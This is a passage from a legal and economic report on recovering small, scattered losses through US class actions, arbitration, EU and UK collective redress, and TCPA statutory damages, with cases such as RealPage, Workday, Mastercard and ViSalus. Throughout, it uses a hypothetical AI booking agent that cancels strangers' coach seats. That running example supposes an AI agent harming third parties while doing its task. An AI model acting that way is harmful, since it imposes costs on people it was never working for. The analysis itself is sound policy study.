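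On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000. According to Hausfeld's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by one of the renters' law firms, the class covers nearly everyone who rented directly at a property licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. Litigation continues against other defendants, according to Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by another of the renters' firms, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, implies that the case is over. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling companies.

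The settlements show that a class of this kind can obtain a large sum. They are weaker evidence that a court would certify such a class if the defendants opposed it, because the court approved the class for settlement only. Settling defendants want a large class because it protects them from more lawsuits, and the judge does not have to consider whether a trial would be manageable. The settling companies also deny wrongdoing.

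A class settlement can limit what public authorities recover for the same victims. In July 2026, according to Law360, the judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and injunctions over the rents, but not damages for residents, because the renters' settlements had already resolved those claims. So if a class settles for too little, the state may be unable to recover the rest.

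The main change to the software came from public enforcement. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes RealPage's agreement with the Justice Department and several states to stop using competitors' sensitive nonpublic information to determine rents and to stop training its models on active leases.

### Job applicants against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs think suggests no person had reviewed the applications. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected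 characteristics such as race.

Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Mobley's lawyers argue that Workday, though not his prospective employer, was the employers' "agent" in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let this theory proceed because employers had allegedly handed part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting people, to Workday's tools. Without this theory, applicants would have to sue the employers separately, and Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

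In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Federal employment law provides this procedure, which is separate from a class action, for age discrimination claims. Members must opt in, whereas members of a damages class are included unless they opt out. The standard for preliminary certification is also much lower than for class certification. Mobley needed only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, and the only effect was that they would receive notice of the case.

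Judge Lin found that the plaintiff had alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Whether that system disadvantaged older applicants was a question common to all of them, even though their qualifications differed and some employers relied on the recommendations more than others. Law and the Workplace (2025), a law firm's blog, notes that the applicants' common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so for this purpose it did not matter whether a particular applicant deserved the job.

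Whether people must opt in or opt out makes a very large difference here. Workday speculated in 2025 that the collective might include "hundreds of millions" of people. The plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), give the deadline for joining as 7 March 2026, and a little over 15,000 people joined. Even if only ten million people had been eligible, that would be about 0.15% of them. People who lost $2 have far less reason to fill in a form than people who think software kept them from getting a job.

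The plaintiffs asked for a true class action on 14 September 2026, with proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Earlier in the year, their lawyers had asked for six more months a week before the motion was due, and the judge then expressed serious doubts about whether they could adequately represent a class. On 10 November, Workday opposed the motion and asked the judge to decertify the collective. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027.

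Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the three features at issue came from two different companies, learned from different data, and work only if the employer switches them on and configures them. Workday says there is no evidence that the features assessed most of the people who opted in. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison doesn't prove the features were harmless, since most job applications fail anyway, but the plaintiffs need evidence that the features made a difference.

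The argument about configuration is probably the most important for AI agents. One model can serve thousands of deployers, and if each gives it different instructions and permissions, the claims against its developer may vary almost as much as the managers' decisions in *Dukes*. The plaintiffs would then do better to challenge something every configuration shared, such as the lack of any check on whose booking the agent was cancelling.

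The federal age claim could also fail on the law. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't use the age discrimination statute to challenge practices that merely have a worse effect on older people. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

Another ruling in the case may help with differing state laws. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 Judge Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed regardless of where the applicants lived, because Workday had allegedly designed and run the tools from its California headquarters. She also held that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, whether or not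 the employer is liable. Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, so if courts reasoned similarly about negligence, victims across the country might be able to sue a developer under one state's law, although a hiring statute is only a loose precedent for that.

### Where the money goes

Most class actions that survive end in a settlement, which the judge must find fair, reasonable and adequate. Victims often have to submit a claim form to be paid, and most do not. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a study by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that in cases that required a claim, the median claims rate was 9% of the people notified. The average was 4% when cases were weighted by the number of notices, which gives the largest cases the most weight. In the RealPage settlements, renters have until 29 January 2027 to submit a claim, and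 those who do nothing will get no money but still give up their right to sue the settling companies.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent settles for 20% of one year's harm, or $4.8 million. The lawyers take a quarter, a common share, and notice and administration cost $600,000. That leaves $3 million. If 4% of the 12 million victims claim their $2, they receive $960,000, and $2.04 million goes unclaimed.

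The developer's incentive to build the safeguard depends on who gets the remainder, although the victims receive the same amount either way. If the remainder goes to charity, the developer pays for 20% of the harm, which is above the roughly 16% that makes the safeguard worthwhile. If the remainder goes back to the developer, it pays only $2.76 million, or 11.5%, and it is cheaper to leave the safeguard out and settle again next year.

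American settlements have used both arrangements. Judges are often suspicious when money returns to the defendant, since a settlement announced as $4.8 million may then cost the defendant much less. Gifts to charity, which lawyers call *cy pres* awards, have critics too. In *Frank v. Gaos* (2019), Google had agreed to pay $8.5 million over claims that it passed users' search terms to other websites. The class had about 129 million members, so an equal division of the whole fund would have given them less than seven cents each. Under the settlement, they would receive nothing directly, and the money left after fees and costs would go to six universities and non-profit organisations for work on internet privacy. Two class members objected, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider standing and did not decide whether such a settlement was fair.

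A later $23 million settlement in the same litigation did pay class members, an estimated $7.70 for each person who claimed. The payments could be that large only because so few people were likely to claim. If an AI agent's victims had each lost $2, a $7.70 payment would overcompensate those who claimed, and the rest would get nothing. But the developer would still have paid, which matters more for its future behaviour than who receives the money.

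It would be better to pay people without requiring a claim form. If the coach line knows which passengers paid the rebooking fee, it can refund $2 to each of their cards and charge the developer. This would cost little per person and reach nearly everyone, but it requires records that link each cancellation to an agent.

### The clause that rules out a class

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and to bring them individually rather than as a class. California's courts used to refuse to enforce these class waivers in many consumer contracts when the sums were small. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had advertised free phones but charged them $30.22 in sales tax. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode California's rule.

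The majority thought that class procedures would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants. It also pointed out that AT&T's terms were unusually generous, because the company would pay the costs of most claims and give at least $7,500 to any customer who won more than its last offer. But the $7,500 minimum does not deter AT&T if it can pay $30.22 each to the few customers who complain and keep the money from everyone else.

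Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, merchants argued that an expert study to prove their antitrust claims would cost far more than any one of them could recover. The Court still enforced the class-action waiver. An expensive technical case against an AI developer would face much the same problem if the victims were its customers.

### Thousands of claims at once

Lawyers responded by filing many arbitration claims at once. Arbitration rules usually protect customers with small claims by making the company pay most of the fees, so if thousands of customers file together, the fees can exceed the value of the claims. In 2019 lawyers filed about 6,250 claims for couriers who worked for DoorDash, a food delivery company. The arbitration provider asked DoorDash for $1,900 per claim, or nearly $12 million. DoorDash refused to pay and proposed a class settlement instead, but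 in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with most of the couriers, as its contract required.

Users of Amazon's Echo speakers brought more than 75,000 claims against the company, many about recordings of their conversations. In 2021 Amazon dropped arbitration from its terms and let customers sue in court.

Mass arbitration works fairly poorly for $2 losses. A lawyer must find and sign up every client, so it is effectively an opt-in procedure. The pressure on the company also comes from the number of claims rather than their merits. At $1,900 in fees per claim, 10,000 claims over $2 losses would cost the company $19 million to resolve $20,000 of harm. It would pay the same fees even if all the claims were false.

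Companies have since written rules that divide the claims into batches to limit this pressure. Verizon's terms let the same lawyers pursue only ten claims at a time. In *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022), a federal judge estimated that resolving 2,712 customers' claims this way would take about 156 years, and refused to enforce the agreement.

In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), ticket buyers accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of charging anticompetitive prices. The companies had moved their disputes to a new arbitration provider that batched claims differently. It would try a few test cases and apply the results to similar claims. People with claims waiting would have had no right to take part in the test cases, or even to know about them. The federal appeals court for the western states held these rules unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. It added that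 the Federal Arbitration Act did not protect this kind of procedure, so California's old rule against class waivers applied. The buyers could therefore sue in court, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

### What AI companies' customers have agreed to

AI developers differ on whether consumers must arbitrate. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required arbitration and barred class actions since 2023, though customers could opt out within 30 days of signing up. Under the terms in force in 2025, similar claims by 25 or more customers with the same lawyers were grouped into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. OpenAI would therefore pay 200 sets of fees for 10,000 claims, rather than 10,000. These rules look easier to defend than Live Nation's because each batch has its own hearing. Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's general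 terms, which cover its Gemini assistant, did not require arbitration in 2025. Anthropic's sent disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and Google's to those of Santa Clara County.

An arbitration clause binds only people who have accepted it. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, failed to force customers into arbitration in a class action over automatic subscription renewals. The judge found that the sign-up page did not display the notice of the terms conspicuously enough.

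The stranger on the coach may never have agreed to a developer's terms. Arbitration depends on consent, and in general a person who has made no agreement with a company can still sue it in court. One exception is that someone who relies on a contract to make a claim may have to accept its arbitration clause. But the stranger's complaint is that an assistant cancelled their seat, and that claim doesn't depend on any promise in the customer's contract with the travel company or the developer. So strangers are often better placed than an agent's own users to bring a class action, even if they are harder to find.

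The harder case is a stranger who has an account with the same developer for some other purpose. OpenAI's terms in 2025 covered any claim relating to its services, and the company could argue that this includes harm caused by somebody else's agent. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when a man sued over his wife's death from an allergic reaction after a meal at a restaurant in a Disney resort in Florida. Disney said he had agreed to arbitrate when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service years earlier, but it withdrew the argument after public criticism.

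Courts disagree on how far arbitration clauses reach. In 2020, two federal appeals courts considered almost the same facts. In each case, a customer had accepted an arbitration clause in a mobile phone contract with AT&T, which later bought DirecTV, and then sued DirecTV over unwanted sales calls. In *Mey v. DirecTV*, the court sent the claim to arbitration because the clause covered disputes with AT&T's affiliates. In *Revitch v. DirecTV*, the other court refused because nobody signing up for a phone would expect to give up the right to sue a company that was unconnected to AT&T at the time. The reasoning in *Revitch* seems more favorable to a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and later lost a coach seat to a stranger's agent. The chatbot's developer would have a stronger argument than DirecTV, though, because the person had dealt with that company from the start.

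If courts follow *Mey*, developers will ask judges to remove their own account holders from the class. Suppose 30% of the agent's 12 million victims have accounts. The other 8.4 million lost $16.8 million, and settling for 20% of that would cost the developer $3.36 million, or 14% of the total harm. So even if none of the money went back to the developer, the safeguard would no longer be worth building.

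## How do other countries collect scattered small losses?

An American class action usually depends on a law firm that expects a share of the winnings. Most European countries distrust that arrangement and rely on consumer associations to sue instead. Germany also allows claims that take away the profit a company made from a wrong without paying the victims, and Britain lets one person sue on behalf of millions of others, but only under competition law. For the coach passenger who paid a $2 rebooking fee, the main questions are whether victims have to sign up to join the case and which losses count.

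### Consumer associations as plaintiffs

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive (*Directive (EU) 2020/1828*) requires every member state to let "qualified entities", which can be consumer organisations or public bodies, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. An organisation that wants to sue in another member state must be non-profit, have a year's record of public work for consumers, and be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the case. Qualified entities can ask for an injunction, which orders the business to stop, or for redress such as compensation.

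The injunction is easier to get. No consumer has to join, and the association doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the business was careless. This suits scattered harm, since nobody needs to put a price on ten seconds of annoyance. But an injunction doesn't make the business pay for harm it has already done, so a developer that expects only an injunction can leave out the safeguard until a court orders it.

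Even after a consumer group wins an injunction, victims of past harm may have to seek compensation themselves. BEUC's *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from the federation of European consumer groups, describes an Austrian association's injunction case against the airline Ryanair. Austria's Supreme Court found 14 of 15 fee clauses unlawful, including one that charged €15 for a boarding pass. Passengers may now seek refunds, and the association has written a template letter for them to send, but few people would send a letter to recover $2.

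The directive covers only breaches of listed EU laws, including those on data protection, unfair commercial practices, product liability and unsolicited marketing messages. Coach passengers' rights are also listed, but those are rights against the coach line. The EU's AI Act is listed too, though its heaviest duties concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and a booking assistant is unlikely to be one. Ordinary negligence isn't listed, so a country could comply fully with the directive and still give the stranger no collective claim for the $2. The directive also doesn't help an author who gets unwanted emails at work, because it protects only people acting outside their trade or profession.

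Countries may go further than the directive requires, and some do. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, German collective actions can cover any civil dispute between consumers and businesses, including tort claims. Dutch law is broader still. Spain had not finished implementing the directive by September 2026, and by BEUC's count its parliament has postponed the deadline for amendments 53 times.

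### Signing up in Germany, opting out in the Netherlands

The directive lets each country choose between opt-in and opt-out, except that people who live abroad must opt in. Germany chose opt-in, and Chambers and Partners' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) describes the requirement as strict. Each consumer has to register individually. The court then decides the common questions, and an administrator pays the registered consumers who supply the proof the judgment requires.

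Associations have used the German procedure sparingly. The Global Legal Post counts 16 cases in its first two and a half years, although a third of them came in the first two months of 2026. One of the largest is against Amazon, which added advertising to Prime Video in February 2024 and charged €2.99 a month to remove it. BEUC says the change affected around 17 million customers, and Chambers and Partners report that more than 100,000, or about 0.6%, joined the action. If the same share of the hypothetical agent's 12 million victims joined an action to recover their $2, the developer would pay about $140,000 for $24 million of harm. The share may be even lower, because Amazon had emailed its customers about the change, whereas the agent's victims may not know that an agent was involved. A Bavarian court dismissed the Amazon case in July 2026, and the association has appealed.

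The Dutch WAMCA law of 2020 looks much better for small losses. A foundation or association can claim damages for everyone in the Netherlands who doesn't opt out, whatever the type of damage. But the official evaluation, *Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), found that none of the 95 actions up to April 2025 had produced a collective award of damages, though at least two had settled early. Dutch News' *Five years on, Dutch mass claim law has yet to deliver* (2025) reports that new filings fell from 30 in 2021 to three in the first months of 2025.

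Delay is the main reason. Before a Dutch court considers what the defendant did, it examines the finances and management of the organisation bringing the claim, and its support among the victims. BEUC cites an average of 554 days for this stage in the court of first instance. Practitioners told the evaluators that the wait, and the uncertainty about whether a case would be allowed to proceed, removed the defendant's incentive to settle.

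The requirement to show support is especially hard to meet when the harm falls on strangers. The Privacy Collective, a foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over tracking cookies on behalf of about ten million internet users. It cited "likes" on a website as evidence of support. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal court had set too low a threshold. The foundation must show that a sufficiently large part of the class backs the case, and anonymous likes count only if the foundation can connect them to individuals. Passengers who think the coach line lost their booking are unlikely to back a lawsuit against an AI company.

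At least for non-commercial cases, Rijnhout and colleagues recommend asking whether an organisation is suited to defend the interest at stake instead of how many supporters it has. They have in mind cases that don't seek damages, but the same test would make sense when each victim has lost $2. It would also make it easier for an organisation to appoint itself as the victims' representative.

### Taking the profit

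Since 2004, section 10 of Germany's unfair competition act has allowed associations to sue a firm for the profit it made from an unfair practice at the expense of many customers. German lawyers call this *Gewinnabschöpfung*, or skimming off profits. Nobody has to find the victims or work out what each one lost. The money goes to the federal budget.

It is hard to get anyone to bring the claim. In one case, a telephone company charged customers €13 when a direct debit failed and €9 for a payment reminder (Omnilex, 2018). A consumer association argued that the company had deliberately inflated the fees. At the time, a plaintiff had to prove intent, which is hard if the company can say that it misjudged its costs. But the association lost because it had promised a share of the profit to a firm financing the lawsuit. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, considered this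 an abuse of a claim meant to benefit the state.

An association that loses such a case pays both sides' legal costs, and if it wins, it recovers at most its expenses. The ruling also kept outside investors away, so it isn't surprising that associations rarely sued. A 2023 reform lowered the fault requirement to gross negligence and allowed outside funding. It may have come too late to matter much, because German consumers have since gained their own right to damages for unfair practices and a collective procedure for claiming them.

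Skimming off profits would also work less well than damages against the hypothetical agent service. The developer gains $3 million a year by leaving out the safeguard. If a court always took that sum, the developer would break even. If the developer had only an even chance of being caught, it would still expect to gain $1.5 million. Damages can deter at much lower odds because they depend on the harm, which is far larger than the saving.

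Section 10 concerns profit made at the expense of customers. The stranger on the coach bought nothing from the developer, and the rebooking fee went to the coach line.

### British card fees and train fares

In the United Kingdom, a class representative can bring an opt-out claim for breach of competition law before a specialist court, the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In the best-known case, begun in 2016, Walter Merricks, a former head of the financial ombudsman service, sued Mastercard over the fees that shops paid on card transactions. He argued that shops had passed the fees on in their prices, so even people without a Mastercard had lost money.

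The class in the Mastercard case had about 44 million members. Finextra's *UK court approves £200m Mastercard settlement* gives an early estimate of £10 billion for the claim, which settled for £200 million. Slaughter and May's *Merricks v Mastercard* attributes the drop largely to a ruling against Merricks on domestic transactions, which made up 95% of the claim. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that defendants pay only 2% of the harm, since much of that harm might never have been proved. The firm that financed the case still objected that the sum was too low. The Competition Appeal Tribunal decided to approve the settlement at a contested hearing in February 2025 (*Walter Hugh Merricks CBE v Mastercard Incorporated and Others*, 2025).

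An equal division would have given each person about £4.50, and Monckton Chambers (2026) report expert evidence that very few people would have bothered to claim it. The tribunal instead reserved at least £100 million for the class and accepted a plan to pay each claimant between £45 and £70. The plan assumes that only about 5% of the class, or 2.2 million people, will claim, since paying each of them £45 would take £99 million. According to The Global Legal Post's *Merricks prepares to distribute £100m to consumers*, the funder has received just over £63 million.

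Even 5% may be hard to reach. In another case, Justin Gutmann accused train companies of making some travelcard holders pay twice for part of a journey by not making cheaper "boundary fares" readily available. One company, Stagecoach South West Trains, settled for up to £25 million in 2024. Legal Futures reports that an estimated 1.4 million passengers were eligible. The Competition Appeal Tribunal counted 7,290 valid claims, or about one for every 200 eligible passengers, which is far below the claims rates typical of American settlements. Those claims were worth £216,485 in all, while Gutmann's costs were £18.8 million, or £87 for every pound claimed.

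Passengers left nearly £10 million of the available money unclaimed. The tribunal sent £3.8 million of it to a charity that funds legal advice, and the rest was available for the costs of the case. The settlement failed as compensation, though it did make the company pay. Other train companies kept contesting the claims against them, and the tribunal rejected those claims in October 2025. This was only the second such case in ten years to reach a decision on the merits, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CAT Rejects Consumer Class Action Against Train Operators* (2025), and the class had also lost the first.

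The British government proposed changes to the competition procedure in July 2026, but Jones Day's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape* (2026) reports no plan to widen or narrow its scope. A separate review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, could matter more for AI agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission to consider introduction of opt-out consumer class actions regime* explains that the Commission will consider an opt-out procedure for breaches of consumer law. The current procedure covers only breaches of competition law, and cancelling a passenger's coach seat almost certainly isn't one.

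### Is losing control of your data a loss?

European courts have had to decide in privacy cases whether very small or intangible harms count as damage. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Richard Lloyd, a former director of a British consumer group, alleged that Google had secretly tracked more than four million iPhone users. He used an old English rule that lets one person sue for everyone with the "same interest" without asking them to join. He sought the same sum for each user, and a suggested figure of £750 would have made the claim worth about £3 billion.

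The UK Supreme Court refused to let Lloyd's claim against Google proceed. Under the data protection statute then in force, damage meant financial loss or distress, which did not include losing control of one's data. The Court also thought that any award would depend on how much Google had tracked each person. Lloyd had deliberately offered no evidence of this because it would differ between users. Without that evidence, he could show only a trivial breach for any one user, and combining four million such breaches did not entitle the users to damages.

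But Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, accepted that the rule could work where everyone's loss was the same, such as when every member of a class had been wrongly charged a fixed fee. The $2 rebooking fee fits this example well. The passengers would still need someone to finance the case and a legal basis for the claim, since English negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss.

The EU's Court of Justice has been more generous about small harms. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), an Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people were likely to favour, and a man upset by its guess about him claimed €1,000. The Court held that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is not enough for compensation unless the claimant shows damage, but that the damage does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

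In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can count as damage, without any misuse or distress. The case concerned data that outsiders had collected from Facebook by exploiting its contact search and later published. The court suggested that about €100 in compensation might be appropriate.

If all 12 million victims received a fixed sum of €100, the developer would owe €1.2 billion, roughly fifty times the harm. If only 0.6% of them joined an opt-in action, as in the Amazon case, it would owe about €7 million. The $3 million safeguard would then be worth building, because it would prevent 80% of that liability, or about €5.6 million. So a fixed sum well above the real loss can give developers enough reason to build safeguards when victims must opt in, but it would be ruinous in an opt-out action.

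Later rulings have made such sums harder to collect. In January 2025 the same German court refused €500 to a man who received one unwanted advertising email, because he had shown neither a loss of control over his data nor a good reason to fear its misuse. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a bank that sent a job applicant's details to the wrong person, that annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it and its consequences. That might help the recipient of an unwanted message, but proving a few seconds' annoyance would cost far more than the claim is worth. England's Court of Appeal also rejected a threshold of seriousness in 2025, in a case about misdirected pension statements, though it required any fear of misuse to be well founded.

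Proving such feelings for a whole group is harder still. Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) describes an action that sought at least €750 each for users of the social network X. In April 2026 a Berlin appeal court dismissed it because the claims were not similar enough. Each user's harm depended on factors such as how sensitive the data was and how the user felt about losing control of it. The court also refused to award everyone a uniform minimum, but its decision is open to appeal. In October 2025, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had allowed claims for intangible harm to proceed collectively in a case against TikTok. Houthoff's *Collective action against TikTok* (2025) describes that judgment as interim, so nobody has yet been paid.

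### A claim for the stranger on the coach

A Dutch opt-out action is probably the best of these procedures for the coach passengers. Dutch tort law can compensate purely financial loss, whereas Germany's general negligence rule protects interests such as health and property and usually excludes such loss. A foundation could argue that the developer was careless to release an agent that cancels strangers' reservations, and claim $2 for each passenger in the Netherlands who doesn't opt out. The losses are identical, and the coach line's payment records would prove them. The foundation would still have to find enough passengers to support it and wait perhaps a year and a half to learn whether it could sue.

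Passengers could also claim under the GDPR, because a reservation in someone's name is personal data and the regulation covers financial loss as well as distress. Once the claimant has shown a breach and resulting damage, the business must prove that it was not responsible. But the clearest breach here is the coach line's, since its website let outsiders change other people's bookings. The developer may be able to argue that it did not decide how anyone's data would be used, and a private customer is generally exempt. A GDPR claim would therefore give the coach line a strong reason to fix its website, which would protect its passengers from every developer's agents, but it might do little to change the agent.

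It is also unclear whether the GDPR allows opt-out claims for damages. The regulation lets countries authorise associations to act without instructions from the people affected, but that provision does not mention compensation. A Rotterdam court hearing a case against Amazon has asked the EU's Court of Justice to decide this (EUR-Lex, *Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland*, 2025). If the answer is no, victims would have to sign up to claim GDPR damages, even in the Netherlands. The negligence claim would not be affected.

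If an agent sends unwanted advertising, an association could instead seek an injunction under the EU rule on unsolicited marketing, without having to find a recipient who could prove damage. The rule probably wouldn't cover the AI Village's thank-you notes, because they weren't sent to sell anything.

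## What happened when the law put a fixed price on each junk call?

An unwanted phone call wastes a few seconds, and hardly anyone could prove what those seconds were worth. The US Congress avoided this problem in 1991 with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). It lets a person who receives an illegal automated call claim $500 for it, however little harm it did, or the actual loss if that is larger.

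### What the act forbids

The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2025), a filing by several consumer groups, describes three prohibitions:

- Except in an emergency, nobody may call a mobile phone with an autodialler, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the person called has consented.
- Nobody may use an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a home landline without consent, although regulators have exempted some kinds of call.
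- Companies may not make sales calls to home numbers on the national Do Not Call Registry without permission, even if a live person does the talking. There is an exception for existing customers.

For the automated calls in the first two groups, a court can raise the $500 to as much as $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully or knowingly. Do-not-call claims are harder to win. The recipient needs at least two calls within 12 months, and the caller owes nothing if it proves it took due care to set up reasonable procedures to prevent such calls. That defence rewards a company for building a safeguard even if the safeguard sometimes fails. A careful company that makes automated calls has no such protection. In one case, a court found that a company might owe damages for calling a number that had passed to somebody else after its previous owner consented to the calls.

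The recipient of a robocall therefore has to prove little more than that the call was made and used a recorded voice. The recipient does not have to show a financial loss, because an unwanted sales call resembles the invasions of privacy that courts have long recognised and so counts as the concrete injury that *TransUnion* requires.

A $500 award also makes some claims worth bringing individually, since it easily covers a $50 filing fee. Senator Fritz Hollings, who sponsored the act, expected people to use small claims courts. A 30-second call costs the recipient about 17 cents if their time is worth $20 an hour, so the award is about 3,000 times the harm. That multiplier would be about right if one illegal call in 3,000 led to payment. But a class action can make the caller liable for all 3,000 calls.

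### $925 million for 1.85 million calls

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through a network of members. It phoned members who had lost interest to win them back, and by 2015 its system could place tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, who had left the network two years earlier, received five recorded messages that April and sued on behalf of everyone who had received such calls. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 illegal calls. The law set damages at $500 per call, so ViSalus owed $925,220,000. If each call had wasted 30 seconds, the lost time would have been worth about $308,000.

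ViSalus was liable partly because its forms lacked a written disclosure that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, had required since October 2013. The members had given the company their phone numbers, and some had ticked a box asking to hear about promotions. Nearly two months after the verdict, the FCC retroactively excused ViSalus from the disclosure requirement, but this did not help the company because it had failed to raise consent as a defence at trial.

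In *Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the award back to the trial judge. ViSalus argued that the total violated due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary loss of property, though it did not dispute that $500 was constitutional for a single call. The court held that a total can violate due process even if the amount for each call does not.

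The Ninth Circuit took its test from a 1919 Supreme Court case about a railway that overcharged passengers. Under that test, an award is unconstitutional if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable." A judge should consider the total and the amount per person, how persistent and blameworthy the conduct was, awards in similar cases, and whether the violation was merely technical. The court stressed that a total would fail this test "only very rarely" if the amount per violation was acceptable.

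In the railway case, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 award to a passenger overcharged by 66 cents, more than 100 times the loss. The Court now usually limits punitive damages to less than ten times the loss, but the Ninth Circuit declined to apply the punitive damages tests directly to statutory damages. So a legislature can probably set a much larger multiplier for small harms than a jury can.

The trial judge has avoided deciding how large an award would be unconstitutional. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, reports that in February 2024 the judge ordered the parties to notify the class and collect claims first. If 15% or less of the award was claimed, ViSalus would owe at most about $139 million, and the judge thought a constitutional problem unlikely. The unclaimed money might go back to the company. Klotz objects that the judge never explained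 why $139 million would be acceptable. The approach also ties the penalty to how many people file claims, which has little to do with how badly ViSalus behaved.

In *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), another federal appeals court approved a reduction in damages from $1.6 billion to $32 million, or $10 a call, for about 3.2 million calls promoting a film. JD Supra reported in 2020 that the ViSalus trial judge's original refusal to reduce the award was inconsistent with that decision.

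The hypothetical agent service, with its 12 million incidents a year, makes the difference between $500 and $10 easier to judge. At $500 each, the developer could owe $6 billion for $24 million of harm. The $3 million safeguard prevents 9.6 million incidents, so it would pay for itself even if only one in 1,600 of those incidents would have led to payment. But the developer might sensibly go further and withdraw the service or make users approve every task, which would cost society more than the harm does.

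At $10 per incident, the safeguard would pay for itself if slightly more than 3% of incidents led to payment. That is below the 4% weighted average claims rate in the Federal Trade Commission's study. So $10 could be enough even if all the unclaimed money went back to the developer, as long as the case did not settle for much less. But nobody would sue alone over $10, so a price this low works only if class actions are available.

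### Did the junk calls stop?

Americans still received nearly 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, according to the call-blocking company YouMail. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) puts the figure for April 2026 at 4.2 billion, or about 13 per person. But these totals include school closure notices and pharmacy reminders, so they are a poor measure of how many calls were illegal.

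Complaints have fallen more clearly. *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* (Winters, 2025), testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, reports that complaints about unwanted telemarketing calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. The Federal Trade Commission still received over 1.1 million complaints about unwanted calls in 2024.

Business groups say the lawsuits have little to do with any improvement. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce at the same congressional hearing, Waguespack argued in *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* that lawyers sue solvent companies with recognisable names and ignore overseas fraudsters, who would never pay. In each year from 2020 to 2023, ten law firms filed more than half of all TCPA cases. One company that misdialled people because of a technical fault faced more than $4 million in damages for 8,645 alleged violations, and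 settled almost immediately. Waguespack also worries that companies will stop sending messages people want, such as flight updates. An opening statement at the hearing, before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025), asserted that private suits had not reduced illegal robocalls at all.

Consumer groups largely agree that fraudsters ignore the law, but they argue in *Reply Comments* that weaker rules would let lawful businesses make unwanted calls without consequence. They also want the phone companies that relay the calls to pay. Saunders and Frascella (2022) explain in *Scam Robocalls* that every company that passes along an answered call earns a fraction of a cent, so some have a reason to keep carrying scams. Small internet phone companies that get caught can reopen under another name. Winters credits the fall in complaints to government action against such companies,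 and also wants regulators to pursue AI developers who knowingly facilitate illegal calls.

Both sides could be right about the callers they have in mind. ViSalus was an identifiable company with money to collect and a reason to avoid another lawsuit, unlike a fraudster abroad. Public fines do not seem to deter fraudsters much either, and raising the fines would make no difference to those who never pay. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the head of the industry's call-tracing group testified that fines do not deter most of the bad actors the group finds. The FCC must ask the Justice Department to collect its fines, and the department actively pursued only two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023.

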